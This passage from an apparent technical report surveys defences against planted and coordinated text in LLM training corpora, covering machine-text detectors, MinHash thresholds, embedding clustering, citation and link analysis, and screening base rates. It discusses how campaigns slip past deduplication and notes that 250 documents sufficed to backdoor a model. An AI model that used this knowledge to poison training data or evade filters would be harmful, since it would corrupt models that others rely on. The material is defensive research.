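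The naive threshold produced four times the intended number of false alarms for three of the six kinds of document. Bootstrapping corrected this. Other detectors probably also need thresholds set on separate data. The false-alarm rates are weak evidence about human writing because the "human" documents, except for the source code, came from templates, and the test replaced the three scoring models with a substitute that needs less compute. Each rate also comes from only 90 results, so 4.4% means four false alarms.

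Myakala and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They planned a comparison with Binoculars but did not run it. In a small training experiment, removing the highest-scoring text brought no benefit and eventually deleted useful facts. The three scoring models are also slow, taking roughly 3,700 to 7,000 hours on one processor core per billion tokens, although graphics processors should be much faster.

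The greatest obstacle to detecting campaigns with SynthSentry is its assumption that nobody is trying to manipulate the score. It is meant to find machine text that entered a corpus by accident, and its developers state that it is not a security tool. The score is also an average over the whole corpus, so a campaign that supplies one page in 10,000 will hardly change it, and leaving out extreme documents may remove even that small effect. Developers would have a better chance of detecting a campaign if they scored each website separately.

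### What style can add when much honest text is machine-written

Even a perfect detector of machine text would flag at least a third of new English pages and miss propaganda that people wrote. Machine style shows how someone produced a text, but not whether the same person also controls 50 other sites.

Style could still help connect sites that claim to be independent. Nakajima and Mizuno measured the distances between the vocabularies of their 23 model versions, and found that these distances largely predicted whether a detector trained on one version would catch text from another (a rank correlation of −0.85). Text from different models therefore differs measurably in style. Prompts also affect word choice. This is a weakness in the mixture estimate but could be useful here, because an operator who runs many sites with one prompt may give them all the same stylistic habits.

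Two sites' use of the same model would be very weak evidence that they are linked. If a fifth of 1,000 machine-written sites used the same popular model, they would form 19,900 matching pairs. A useful test would need to find similarities beyond those due to the shared model. An investigator could pool the pages of each suspect site, compute Delta or a similar distance between every pair of sites, and compare the results with those for unrelated sites that use the same model and cover the same subjects. Without these controls, the test might only detect that two sites use the same chatbot or write about the same war.

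The timing of style changes might strengthen the evidence that sites share an operator. If one operator switched models, the style of all its sites would change in the same week, while unrelated owners would usually switch at different times. Some services update their models automatically, though, so the controls would have to include unrelated sites that use the same service.

Nakajima and Mizuno's main experiment gave all 23 models the same instructions, so it does not show whether a prompt leaves a recognisable trace across articles on different subjects. Researchers could test this by having one model write for 100 invented sites, some of which share a prompt, and then trying to identify from the text which sites do. A match between real sites could still be innocent, since a marketing agency might use one prompt to write for hundreds of dentists.

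## Template reuse: from copied sentences to shared skeletons

Documents from one producer may share not only a style but also a template, which the producer reuses by changing names, terms or wording. The Grand Locus (2014), a science blog, described a group of papers by teams in different cities whose discussion sections made the same points in the same order. In one paper, loosely defined inclusion criteria "thus might have influenced our results", and in another they "might also have influenced our results". To trace how the papers were related, the bloggers compared 13 features that did not depend on the subject, such as figure styles and the wording of figure legends.

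Two independent teams may well study the same gene, but they have little reason to write nearly identical figure legends. Matching legends can still have an innocent explanation, because a laboratory may reuse its own legends and researchers tend to describe common techniques in stock phrases.

### Clues from research fraud

Some authors hide plagiarism with paraphrasing software, which replaces words with rough synonyms and can turn "artificial neural network" into "fake neural organization". Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) called such results "tortured phrases" and estimated that the journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had accepted about 500 questionable articles.

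Cabanac and colleagues also built the Problematic Paper Screener, which searches the literature for known tortured phrases. *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications* (2022) reports that the screener had used a list of 276 phrases to find 1,694 papers. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025) gives later totals of 6,545 phrases and 18,582 documents. The list grew 24-fold and the number of documents only 11-fold, so there are now fewer documents per phrase on average.

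A paper that merely quotes tortured phrases also triggers the screener. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), which discusses them, predicts that the screener will flag it and that a human checker will then clear it. The overall false-alarm rate is unclear. As of 2022, users had judged 744 of the screener's 2,088 suspect papers to be problematic and had not yet assessed the other 1,344.

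Translation software left a similar clue on the Pravda sites, the misspelling "BRIKS". Newer tools leave fewer such clues. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025), language models reworded published health papers, and the three resulting manuscripts contained no tortured phrases. A leading plagiarism checker matched 14–26% of their text to existing sources, but no single source accounted for more than 5%, the level the researchers treated as a warning sign.

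Rewording copied text can leave its factual errors intact. Many papers in cancer genetics describe experiments that suppress one gene with a short RNA sequence and use another sequence, which should match no human gene, as a control. Readers can't tell by eye which gene a sequence matches, but they can check with a database search. Byrne and Labbé (2016), in *Striking similarities between publications from China describing single gene knockdown experiments*, began with five similar papers about the gene TPD52L2. They eventually identified 48 highly similar papers on various genes, of which 38 misidentified at least one sequence.

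Labbé, Grima and colleagues built a tool to find such errors (*Semi-automated fact-checking of nucleotide sequence reagents in biomedical research publications*, 2019). On the original 48 papers, 38 of the 39 sequences it flagged were wrong, but the researchers had used those papers to improve the tool. On 155 other papers, only 31 of 79 flags were correct. Park, West and colleagues later screened more than 11,700 papers (*Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences*, 2022). The tool flagged 3,423, and manual checks confirmed errors in 712.

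Honest scientists also mislabel sequences, so an error repeated across many papers is better evidence of a common source than a single error. Among 174 papers on suppressing single genes, Park, West and colleagues found 75 with wrong sequences. Of these, 31 used the same control sequence or a close variant, which was faulty because it matches the gene TPD52L2. Even this could be innocent if a supplier sold many laboratories the same mislabelled product. On the web, a repeated invented quotation or wrong date could also point to a common source, though independent writers often copy each other's mistakes.

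Some templates fix a study's design and leave its wording free. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) looked for studies that used NHANES, a public dataset from a long-running American health survey, to link one factor, such as vitamin D, to one health condition, such as depression. They searched titles for NHANES together with words such as "association", then screened the results by hand. They found 341 papers: an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

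Twenty-eight of the papers reported a statistically significant link with depression, but only 13 of those links remained significant after Suchak and colleagues corrected for the number of links tested. They do not claim that any individual paper came from a mill, and some of the links may be real. Free software for analysing NHANES also makes this design easy for anyone to use.

### How MinHash finds near-copies

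Training pipelines already detect shared text on a much larger scale, often using MinHash, which estimates how much wording two documents share without comparing them in full.

The method first splits each document into shingles, which are overlapping sequences of words. Suppose one page contains the sentence "The mayor of Ashford sold donated generators to a private firm last winter", and another has the same sentence with "Milbury" in place of "Ashford". Each sentence has 13 words and therefore nine five-word shingles. The town's name appears in four of them, so the two sentences share the other five.

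The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in both together:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

The similarity here is 5/13, or 0.38, even though only one word differs. In a longer text, it is 0.6 if one word in every 20 is changed and 0.33 if one in every 10 is.

Next, a hash function assigns each shingle a number that looks random but is always the same for that shingle. The program keeps only the smallest number from each document. Every shingle in the two documents is equally likely to produce the smallest number overall, and the two minimums match only if that shingle appears in both, so the probability of a match equals the Jaccard similarity. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, repeated this with 112 hash functions for FineWeb, a training set of 15 trillion tokens,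 reducing each document to a signature of 112 numbers.

Finally, the program divides each signature into 14 bands of eight numbers. Two documents match if all eight numbers agree in at least one band. The program can look up identical bands directly, which avoids comparing every document with every other. If two documents have similarity *s*, a given band agrees with probability *s*⁸. With *b* bands of *r* numbers each, the probability of a match is

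*P* = 1 − (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ.

For pairs with *s* = 0.8, each band agrees with probability *s*⁸ = 0.168, so all 14 bands fail to agree with probability 0.832¹⁴, or about 8%. FineWeb's settings therefore catch about 92% of these pairs. They catch about 5% of pairs with *s* = 0.5, where *s*⁸ is 0.004.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a sharper cut-off that uses 9,000 hashes per document. The last column below shows a hypothetical, looser arrangement of FineWeb's 112 hashes.

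| Similarity of the pair | FineWeb: 14 bands of 8 | RefinedWeb: 450 bands of 20 | Looser: 28 bands of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 92% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% | Over 99% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 2% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 5% | Under 0.1% | 84% |
| 0.33 | 0.2% | Under 0.1% | 29% |

The *Olmo 3* pipeline uses 26 bands of 11, then computes the exact similarity of each candidate pair, with a target of 0.80. This check should discard weaker matches that the bands let through.

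A large campaign is easier to catch than you would expect from the figures for single pairs, because each page has many possible partners. FineWeb also puts two pages in the same cluster if both match a third. Suppose several hundred pages come from one template, with one word in 20 changed differently on each page. Three-quarters of each page's shingles belong to the template. A page joins the cluster if all eight numbers in at least one band come from template shingles. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − 0.75⁸)¹⁴, or 77%. If one word in ten changes, it falls to about 5%.

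Texts that share a skeleton but almost no wording, such as Hyperstition AI's novels, pass the filter no matter how many there are. Translations of a Pravda article also pass.

### Looser ways to match documents

The simplest change would be to accept weaker matches, but this quickly produces too many candidates. A billion documents form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs. If every unrelated pair had a similarity of 0.01, FineWeb's settings would produce about 700 chance matches, while the looser arrangement would produce 140 billion. A program could discard these by computing exact similarities, but that would take much more computation. The search for Chinese state media in CulturaX could use a low threshold because it compared pages with known originals.

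Even if no texts matched by chance, a lower threshold would group leases, privacy notices and other legal forms that copy standard clauses. Current settings already affect some legitimate templates. *SEDD* (2025) gives examples of duplicates with nearly identical structure from RealNews, a collection of news articles.

Embedding models can also compare documents by meaning. In *D4*, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) embedded web documents and found dense clusters of templated text that MinHash does not remove, such as Nike shoe advertisements generated from one template. They removed close neighbours and then the most typical remaining documents. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the remaining data reached the baseline's performance with about 20% less training. They did not test whether the method finds coordinated campaigns.

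Biomedical papers provide more direct evidence. *The landscape of biomedical research* (González-Márquez, Schmidt et al., 2024) mapped 21 million abstracts by their embeddings and found that retracted papers clustered together. In one small region, publishers had retracted 45 of 422 papers. The researchers inspected 25 of the others and found that they had similar structures and figure styles, and that most of their titles followed the pattern "MicroRNA-X does Y by targeting Z in osteosarcoma". A separate database later supplied 3,572 more retractions, mostly in areas already identified as suspicious. The map does not show how many honest papers lie in the same areas, and publishers may look hardest for fraud in fields where they have found it before.

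Embeddings become harder to use as a corpus grows. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (*Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, 2026) embedded about 190 million educational web pages from which near-copies had already been removed. In samples of more than about 10 million pages, the typical page's nearest neighbour was much closer than the trend in smaller samples predicted. In a fully machine-written corpus, this happened at about a tenth of that size. A fixed similarity threshold would therefore wrongly flag more pairs in a larger corpus, especially among machine-written pages.

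Li and colleagues rejected embedding-based duplicate removal partly because it needed too much compute to scale up, but the amount required now looks more manageable. Kazdan and colleagues used an embedding model with about 300 million parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, running it over FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly 10,000 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Penedo and colleagues used about 80,000 such hours to train models that tested their design choices. Searching the embeddings for neighbours would take additional compute.

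*CuraWeb* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses both methods, removing near-copies before applying embeddings. It found clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of documents, but warns that a fixed threshold, such as a cosine similarity of 0.95, deletes useful pages near the boundary. Recipes for the same dish and reports of the same football match would be at risk. Corrections would be too, because they can be very close to the stories they debunk, and a pipeline that keeps only one of the two may keep the false story.

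A program could also look for shared structure by replacing names and numbers with placeholders before comparing documents. The sentences about Ashford and Milbury would then be identical, and MinHash could detect them with little extra computation. But in much legitimate text, the information is in the words that change. A thousand match reports may share a template, and deleting all but one would lose 999 results. Penedo and colleagues tried a related method, treating every digit or number as zero and removing repeated blocks of three lines. It deleted 80.9% of the tokens, and the resulting model did worse. This is evidence against deleting such text automatically, though a developer could still use shared structure to choose pages for closer inspection.

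Matching documents by their claims would catch those that differ in both wording and structure. Maupin and colleagues did this for NHANES papers. They searched titles for 217 factors and 162 health outcomes, found 3,465 papers, and checked by hand for studies that tested the same link in essentially the same population. They identified 411 redundant papers on 156 links. Six of the papers connected the same measure of oxidative balance to chronic kidney disease. The yearly number of redundant papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the number of all NHANES papers roughly doubled.

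The method worked because medical titles usually name both the factor and the outcome. Web pages seldom state their claims this explicitly, so a language model would have to extract them, which would probably take more compute than computing embeddings. Matching claims also do not show that texts share a source. Two research teams can study the same link independently, and thousands of legitimate pages report the same earthquake or election result.

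### What remains after duplicate removal

Duplicate removal reduces a campaign's volume much more than its range of messages. If a network publishes 1,000 stories at 100 addresses each, perfect removal cuts 100,000 pages to 1,000, but every story remains. In practice, more copies can survive. Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates within each crawl separately, so a page that appears in ten crawls can enter FineWeb ten times. They had tried removing duplicates across all 96 crawls, but this barely improved the model trained on the data. In a crawl from 2013, the 10% of text that survived this wider removal was worse than the 90% they had removed and contained more advertisements and lists of keywords.

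The Allen Institute split its documents into 32 groups before looking for near-copies. If the split was random, up to 32 near-copies of one article could remain.

Some developers restore part of the repetition. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual training set, cites an earlier scheme that repeats a page eight times if it had between 101 and 1,000 duplicates, so a campaign with 300 near-copies of an article would get eight copies into training. FineWeb2's own rule gives heavily copied pages less weight. It repeats a page up to ten times, but favors the cluster sizes whose pages most often pass the quality filters. In most languages the researchers checked, both unique pages and the most heavily copied ones passed less often. *SoftDedup* (2024) reweights duplicated text instead of deleting it.

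Translations and close paraphrases may also reinforce each other during training. Kazdan and colleagues took 1,000 texts and their machine translations and calculated the direction in which training on each one would change a model. In weak models, the directions for a text and its translation were often no more alike than those for two unrelated English texts. In stronger models, they were consistently more alike. For a strong model, then, removing the English copies of a story but keeping its French and German versions still leaves some repetition. The experiment measured single training steps and did not test whether the model came to treat the texts as true.

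FineWeb2 records how many near-copies each retained page had, which preserves evidence that most pipelines discard. A developer could start by searching the largest clusters of near-copies for political claims. The count alone would not distinguish a campaign from a news agency report, so the developer would also need to save the addresses and crawl dates of the deleted copies.

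## Citation anomalies, link networks and shared infrastructure

Two documents with no wording in common may still have the same source. The connection can be visible in the works they cite, the editor who accepted them or the server that hosts them. Research fraud investigators have used such connections to find groups of suspect papers. Web pages seldom have reference lists, but their links and page code can provide similar evidence.

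### Citations that paper mills supply

Honest scientists have little reason to cite a paper mill's work, so mills often supply the citations themselves. *Retracted papers originating from paper mills* (Candal Pedreira, Guerra Tort and colleagues, 2024) covers 416 mill papers that journals retracted in 2022. About two in five cited another retracted paper, and a similar share were cited by one. Citations linked retracted papers into three clusters of 53, 48 and 44.

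This pattern is weak in any single paper. The 416 papers contained 14,411 references and had received 8,479 citations, but only 473 of these references and citations, or 2%, involved another retracted mill paper. The true share is probably higher, since journals haven't retracted every mill paper. But genuine papers on the same gene also tend to cite one another, so a fair test would compare mill papers with genuine ones.

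Some mills sell citations in packages of 10, 25 or 50, according to *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, a post from the publishers' association ALPSP. To test whether buying citations works, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues invented a scientist, had a language model write 20 papers under that name, and bought 50 citations (*Google Scholar is manipulatable*, 2024). They also looked at five real scientists with suspicious profiles and examined the ten papers that cited each one most. For one scientist, all ten papers cited the same 45 works. In 18 of the 50 papers, the references to the suspicious scientist appeared only in the bibliography.

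Ibrahim and colleagues turned this pattern into a score. A scientist's citation concentration index is the largest number *n* such that *n* papers each cite the scientist at least *n* times. Some Nobel laureates have an index above 40 because other scientists cite many of their works together. The researchers therefore multiplied the index by the share of the scientist's citations that come from those papers. An index of 40 and a share of 10% give an adjusted score of 4. No Nobel laureate had an adjusted score above 2, while four scientists involved in public scandals all scored above 5. Four cases are too few to estimate how many offenders the adjusted score would identify.

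A simple count of citations is much less useful. Fletcher and Stevenson (2025), in *Predicting retracted research*, trained models to tell retracted articles from others in the same journal and year. The best model was right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the citation count reduced performance no more than removing most other features. The training data included how often each article had been cited, but not who had cited it.

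The person who benefits from planted citations may not have planted them. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes fake preprints with many irrelevant references. The scientists who gained the most citations denied involvement and said they had reported the articles themselves. Similarly, a website's owner may not be responsible for suspicious links to it, since anyone can link to a site.

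### Authors and editors who work together

Porter and McIntosh (2024), in *Identifying fabricated networks within authorship-for-sale enterprises*, looked for groups of strangers who may have bought places on the same papers. They used the clustering coefficient, which is the share of pairs among a scientist's co-authors who have also published together. Ten co-authors form 45 pairs, so if nine pairs have published together, the coefficient is 0.2. It is usually much higher in an established laboratory.

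One study flagged 2,056 researchers who had been publishing for less than ten years, had produced more than 20 papers in one year, and worked mainly with other junior researchers in unusual patterns. These researchers appeared on 10% of papers containing tortured phrases from paraphrasing software, compared with 1.2% of randomly chosen papers, so the flag is informative but misses nine-tenths of the suspect papers. Including papers by the flagged researchers' coauthors raised coverage of the suspect papers to 37%, but also raised the share of random papers caught to 16%.

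Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, looked for editors who had accepted more bad papers than chance would explain. The journal *PLOS ONE*, which names the editor of each article, had published 276,956 articles and retracted 702. If an editor accepts 100 articles in a year and the journal later retracts 0.3% of all articles from that year, the editor's expected number of retractions is 0.3, and the probability of five or more is about one in 70,000. The researchers used a version of this calculation that allows the retraction rate to vary by year, and adjusted the results for testing 18,329 editors.

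They also tested for critical comments on PubPeer, a site where readers discuss published papers. Together, the tests flagged 45 editors, or 0.25% of the total. These editors had handled 1.3% of all articles but 30.2% of the retracted ones. If retractions had been spread evenly, these editors would have handled about nine retracted articles instead of 212.

Part of this contrast results from the selection method, because retractions were one of the reasons for flagging an editor. A journal that suspects an editor may also investigate all of that editor's papers at once, so the retractions are not independent. The editors' dealings with one another are stronger evidence. One group, active between 2020 and 2023, sent most of their own submissions to one another. Of the 45 editors, 25 had also written articles that the journal retracted.

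Richardson and colleagues found further signs of coordination in a network of 2,213 articles, in which two articles were linked if readers had reported them for sharing an image. The articles in nearly every tightly connected group had appeared within an unusually narrow range of years and with unusually few publishers. One would expect this pattern if paper mills produce articles in batches from a common stock of images and place each batch with a cooperative journal.

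The researchers also followed ARDA, a business that guarantees publication in the journals on its list. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Scopus, a major index, later dropped 13 (33%) of the 39 indexed journals that ARDA listed in 2020, compared with 0.5% of all active journals in Scopus. ARDA often replaced the dropped journals with new ones. A blocklist of web domains would go out of date in the same way, because an operator can move to new domains.

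### Invented references in papers and preprints

Papers and preprints in a training corpus need separate treatment because a developer can check their references directly. Language models sometimes invent references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often invented references reach the scientific literature. They checked 111 million references from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles, by searching for each title in two large indexes and then searching Google Scholar for titles missing from both.

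Some real works always fail such a search, so the researchers measured how much the share of unmatched references had risen since late 2022. By August 2025, the increase was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a server mainly for the social sciences. They estimated that papers from 2025 in these four collections contained 146,932 invented references.

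Most affected papers contain only a few unmatched references. The share of arXiv papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 percentage points. This suggests that many authors accept a model's suggestions without checking them, so one invented reference is weak evidence of a paper mill. On SSRN, the share with at least half unmatched rose by two percentage points, so heavily affected papers there are a better place to start looking for mills.

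Other counts vary widely. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports fabricated citations in at least 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, or about 1% of accepted papers. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) cites an investigation that found AI hallucinations in 60 of 300 papers submitted to another conference, ICLR. The two figures are not comparable because the second covers papers before acceptance and perhaps a wider range of errors.

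Developers cannot rely on publishers to catch invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of invented references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. Among the bioRxiv preprints they traced to a journal, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published version.

A developer could run a similar check if text extraction keeps the reference lists. They could then inspect papers with a high share of unmatched references, and groups of papers that cite each other unusually often. This would be safer than deleting every paper with an unmatched reference, which would remove many genuine papers, including some that cite obscure or non-English works.

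Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers cited a work with that title. This rule avoids flagging obscure works as fake, but it would also accept an invented reference that appeared in many papers from one paper mill. They found a growing number of titles that exist only as citations. Such a title could help link papers from one producer, although independent authors who use the same model might receive the same false reference.

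### Links as a substitute for references

On the web, the closest equivalent of a citation is a hyperlink. In 2004, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed TrustRank, a method for separating useful sites from search-engine spam. It assumes that good sites seldom link to bad ones. People choose a small seed of trusted sites, and a program then spreads trust from them along links. The scores satisfy

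*t* = *αTt* + (1 − *α*)*d*,

where *t* lists the sites' trust scores, *T* divides each site's trust equally among the sites it links to, and *d* gives the seed sites' shares of the initial trust. The constant *α* is usually 0.85, so 15% of the trust returns to the seed in each round.

Suppose there are five sites: a broadcaster, an encyclopedia, a local newspaper and two planted sites. The broadcaster is the seed and links to the encyclopedia and the newspaper. The newspaper links to the encyclopedia, which links back to the broadcaster. The planted sites link only to each other. In the first round, the broadcaster passes 0.425 to each of the two sites it links to, and 0.15 returns to it.

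| Site | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final score | Final score if the encyclopedia also links to planted site 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcaster | 1 | 0.150 | 0.511 | 0.452 | 0.225 |
| Encyclopedia | 0 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.356 | 0.177 |
| Local newspaper | 0 | 0.425 | 0.064 | 0.192 | 0.096 |
| Planted site 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.271 |
| Planted site 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.231 |

At first, the planted sites receive no trust, however many links they exchange. After the encyclopedia links to one of them, they end up with half of all the trust, because they keep passing it to each other. The effect is this large only because the example is tiny. A real encyclopedia links to many sites, so each link passes on very little trust.

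Gyöngyi and colleagues reported that a seed of fewer than 200 sites could filter out spam from a significant part of the web. But a low trust score does not show that a site is deceptive, because a new local newspaper may also have no links from established sites, especially if it publishes in a language that the seed barely covers.

DFRLab counted 1,907 links to the Pravda network across 1,672 Wikipedia pages, 133 of them in the English edition. It suspects coordination, partly because biographies in several languages contain such links, but translators often copy footnotes from one edition to another. Many of the Ukrainian pages document Russian military losses, which a pro-Russian campaign would have little reason to publicise. The data do not show who added the links.

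The benefit to the network is also uncertain. Wikipedia marks its external links "nofollow", which asks search engines not to count them as endorsements. A developer could ignore such links when calculating trust, but would then lose Wikipedia's many links to good sources.

Mill papers gain citations from respectable sources in a similar way. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* examined systematic reviews, which summarise the research on a question. The number of reviews citing a now-retracted mill paper rose from one in 2015 to 105 in 2023. Almost a third of the citations were made after the mill paper had been retracted.

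People may also link to a site to criticise it. DFRLab found 153 Community Notes (corrections that users add to posts on X) that linked to Pravda sites. Most used the links to debunk a claim or expose its Russian origin. Anti-Trust Rank, a later relative of TrustRank, spreads distrust from known bad sites to the sites that link to them. Without a check on why a site links to Pravda, this method would penalise fact-checkers and Wikipedia.

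### Sites that behave too much alike

Trust scores do not show whether two sites have the same operator. In 2021, Pacheco and colleagues described a general method for finding coordinated social media accounts, and it could also work for websites. An investigator chooses a kind of behaviour, such as which posts an account shares or when it shares them, and measures how similar each pair of accounts is. The investigator then connects the pairs that are more similar than would be expected by chance and looks for groups of connected accounts.

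Suppose 1,000 minor stories appear on Telegram in a month, and each of two news sites copies 50 of them. If the sites choose at random, they will share 2.5 stories on average. The probability that a given pair shares at least ten is about one in 11,000, but 10,000 sites form 50 million pairs, so about 4,400 pairs would share ten or more stories by chance. Sharing 25 stories would be far stronger evidence of coordination, since the probability of that happening by chance is below one in 10²¹ for a given pair.

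Real sites do not choose stories at random, and two honest sites that cover the same war will pick many of the same ones. The investigator should therefore give more weight to obscure stories and compare the pair with unrelated sites on the same subject. Repeatedly publishing the same story within a minute of each other can be further evidence, though both sites might subscribe to the same news feed.

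A shared technical feature is also stronger evidence when it is rare. Thousands of unrelated sites can share a server at a large hosting company, and many more use the same free page design. An analytics code, which sends a site's visitor statistics to a particular account, is much more distinctive. Shared codes and icons helped investigators connect the Pravda sites. But a web agency may use one account for all its clients, and someone who copies a page design may copy the code and icon with it. If the code and icon were copied together, the two matches are one piece of evidence.

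Newspaper chains also share servers, codes and articles, so a person would have to check whether a group's sites disclose their common owner before treating the group as deceptive.

### What a developer would have to save

Ordinary text extraction discards most of these signals, so the checks have to use the raw crawl or outside records.

| Signal | After ordinary text extraction | Where a developer could find it |
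|---|---|---|
| Hyperlinks | Usually lost | Raw pages or Common Crawl's link data |
| Analytics codes and page structure | Lost | Raw pages |
| Server address | Lost | Crawl records or historical hosting records |
| Domain registration | Never part of the page | Registration records, which often hide the owner's name |
| Publication time | Usually lost | Raw pages, sitemaps or news feeds |
| Web address | Usually kept | The training document's own record |

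Sitemaps can list when each page last changed, but some sites update these dates automatically. The crawl date is a poor substitute because a crawler may arrive months after publication.

A developer could collect the links, codes and server addresses for these checks once per domain instead of examining every page separately. A monthly crawl covers billions of pages but only tens of millions of domains. The records should date from the time of the crawl, since domains change owners and sites move between servers.

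Infrastructure checks work only for sites that the operator controls. They would miss a press release on an ordinary distribution service or a propaganda claim that a Wikipedia editor repeats. Most of the documents in CulturaX that matched Chinese state media were outside government domains and known news sites. But once these checks have exposed a network, a developer can search the rest of the corpus for copies of its articles.

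## The arithmetic of screening billions of documents

The share of a detector's flags that are right, its positive predictive value, depends on how common bad documents are as well as on the detector. Let *π* be the prevalence, meaning the share of documents that are bad, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. The detector correctly flags a share *πs* of all documents and wrongly flags a share (1 − *π*)(1 − *c*), so

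PPV = *πs* / [*πs* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *c*)].

In a set of 1,000 cancer papers, 100 of them from paper mills, the classifier trained on retracted papers would catch 87 of the paper-mill papers. With the 96% specificity from its first test, it would also flag 36 of the 900 genuine papers, so 87 of its 123 flags, or 71%, would be right. Scancar and colleagues also give a figure of about 0.7 when 10% of papers come from paper mills. With the 99.1% specificity from the second test, 92% of flags would be right. Neither test included many ordinary Chinese papers, so the real figure could lie outside this range.

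The same detector can be useful in one collection and nearly useless in another. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the example of a detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If half the essays in a set are machine-written, 95% of the detector's flags are correct, but if only 1% are machine-written, that figure drops to 16%. The table below shows the effect for a sensitivity of 87%.

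| Share of documents that are bad | Flags that are right, 96% specificity | 99.1% specificity | 99.99% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 71% | 92% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 9% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 1% | 47% |

### A billion web pages

Suppose a billion web pages include 100,000 planted ones, or one in 10,000. A detector as good as the cancer classifier in its second test would catch 87,000 of them. It would also flag 8.7 million of the other pages (a false-alarm rate of 0.87%), so only about 1% of the pages it flagged would be planted.

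For half its flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag at most one honest page in about 11,500. Pangram 4 came close to this rate on the older web pages that Visokay and colleagues tested, but it detects machine writing, not planted text. High specificity is also easier to reach on uniform text. GPTZero flagged virtually none of the pre-ChatGPT essays in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, which were all 250- to 500-word answers to very similar questions.

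Whether it is acceptable for only 1% of flagged pages to be planted depends on what the developer does with the flags. Deleting all 8.8 million flagged pages would remove less than 1% of the collection and reduce the planted share from one in 10,000 to about one in 76,000. A developer who already discards 99% of the crawl might accept that. Checking the flagged pages by hand would take about 147,000 hours at one minute per page. Either way, the 13,000 planted pages that the filter missed would remain, and in the training experiments 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor.

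### Scoring the pages of one source together

A developer can do much better by judging whole sources. Suppose a site has 200 pages, and the detector has a sensitivity of 87% and the lower specificity of 96%. It should flag about 174 pages if all of them are planted and about eight if none are. If its errors on different pages were independent, a cut-off of 100 flags would separate the two kinds of site almost perfectly, even among millions of sites.

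In practice, errors within a site are correlated, because its pages share a template, a subject and often an author. An average false-alarm rate of 4% could mean that the detector flags eight pages on every honest site, or that it flags every page on one honest site in 25 and none on the rest. In the second case, pooling would not help.

The truth probably lies between these extremes. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) set a simple surprisal detector to flag 5% of human-written 50-token passages across three collections. It flagged 13.2% of the passages from Wikipedia but 0.8% of those from AG News, a collection of news articles. An honest site with 200 pages would get about 26 flags at the Wikipedia rate and about two at the AG News rate. Individual sites probably differ more than this, since each collection averages over many writers.

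A standard formula shows how much correlation costs. If *r* is the correlation between the detector's errors on two pages from the same site, *m* pages carry as much information as

*m* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

independent pages. With *r* = 0.1, 200 pages are worth about ten, and no number of pages is worth more than ten. Misses are correlated too. If a site uses a template the detector has never seen, it may miss nearly every page there.

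Pooling also works less well when a campaign spreads its pages over many sites. Suppose the billion pages come from sites with five pages each, and the developer flags any site with at least three flagged pages. Even if errors were independent, this would catch 98% of the 20,000 planted sites but also flag about 120,000 legitimate ones. Only 14% of the flagged sites would be planted, though that is still far better than the 0.2% of flagged pages when pages are screened individually at the same specificity.

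Sites that mix planted and honest pages are even harder to detect. If 20 of a site's 200 pages are planted, the detector should flag about 25 pages in total, roughly as many as it would flag on an entirely honest site with Wikipedia's false-alarm rate.

Shared analytics codes or unusual link patterns could help by joining small sites into larger groups. Grouping pages by shared wording is less useful here, because pages from one template are likely to trigger the same errors. The threshold also has to suit the size of the group. Myakala and colleagues point out that a threshold set on large collections flags too many small ones, whose averages vary more by chance.

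### Theoretical limits on detection

Better detectors would improve all these figures, but there is a limit to what any detector can learn from a text. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, express it using the total variation distance between machine and human text. If *M*(*x*) and *H*(*x*) are the probabilities that a machine and a person produce text *x*, the distance is

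TV = ½ Σ |*M*(*x*) − *H*(*x*)|.

It is 0 if the two produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both. It also equals the largest possible difference between the probabilities that *M* and *H* give to any set of texts. The texts a detector flags are one such set, so its sensitivity can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV. Applying this at every threshold gives a bound on the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector:

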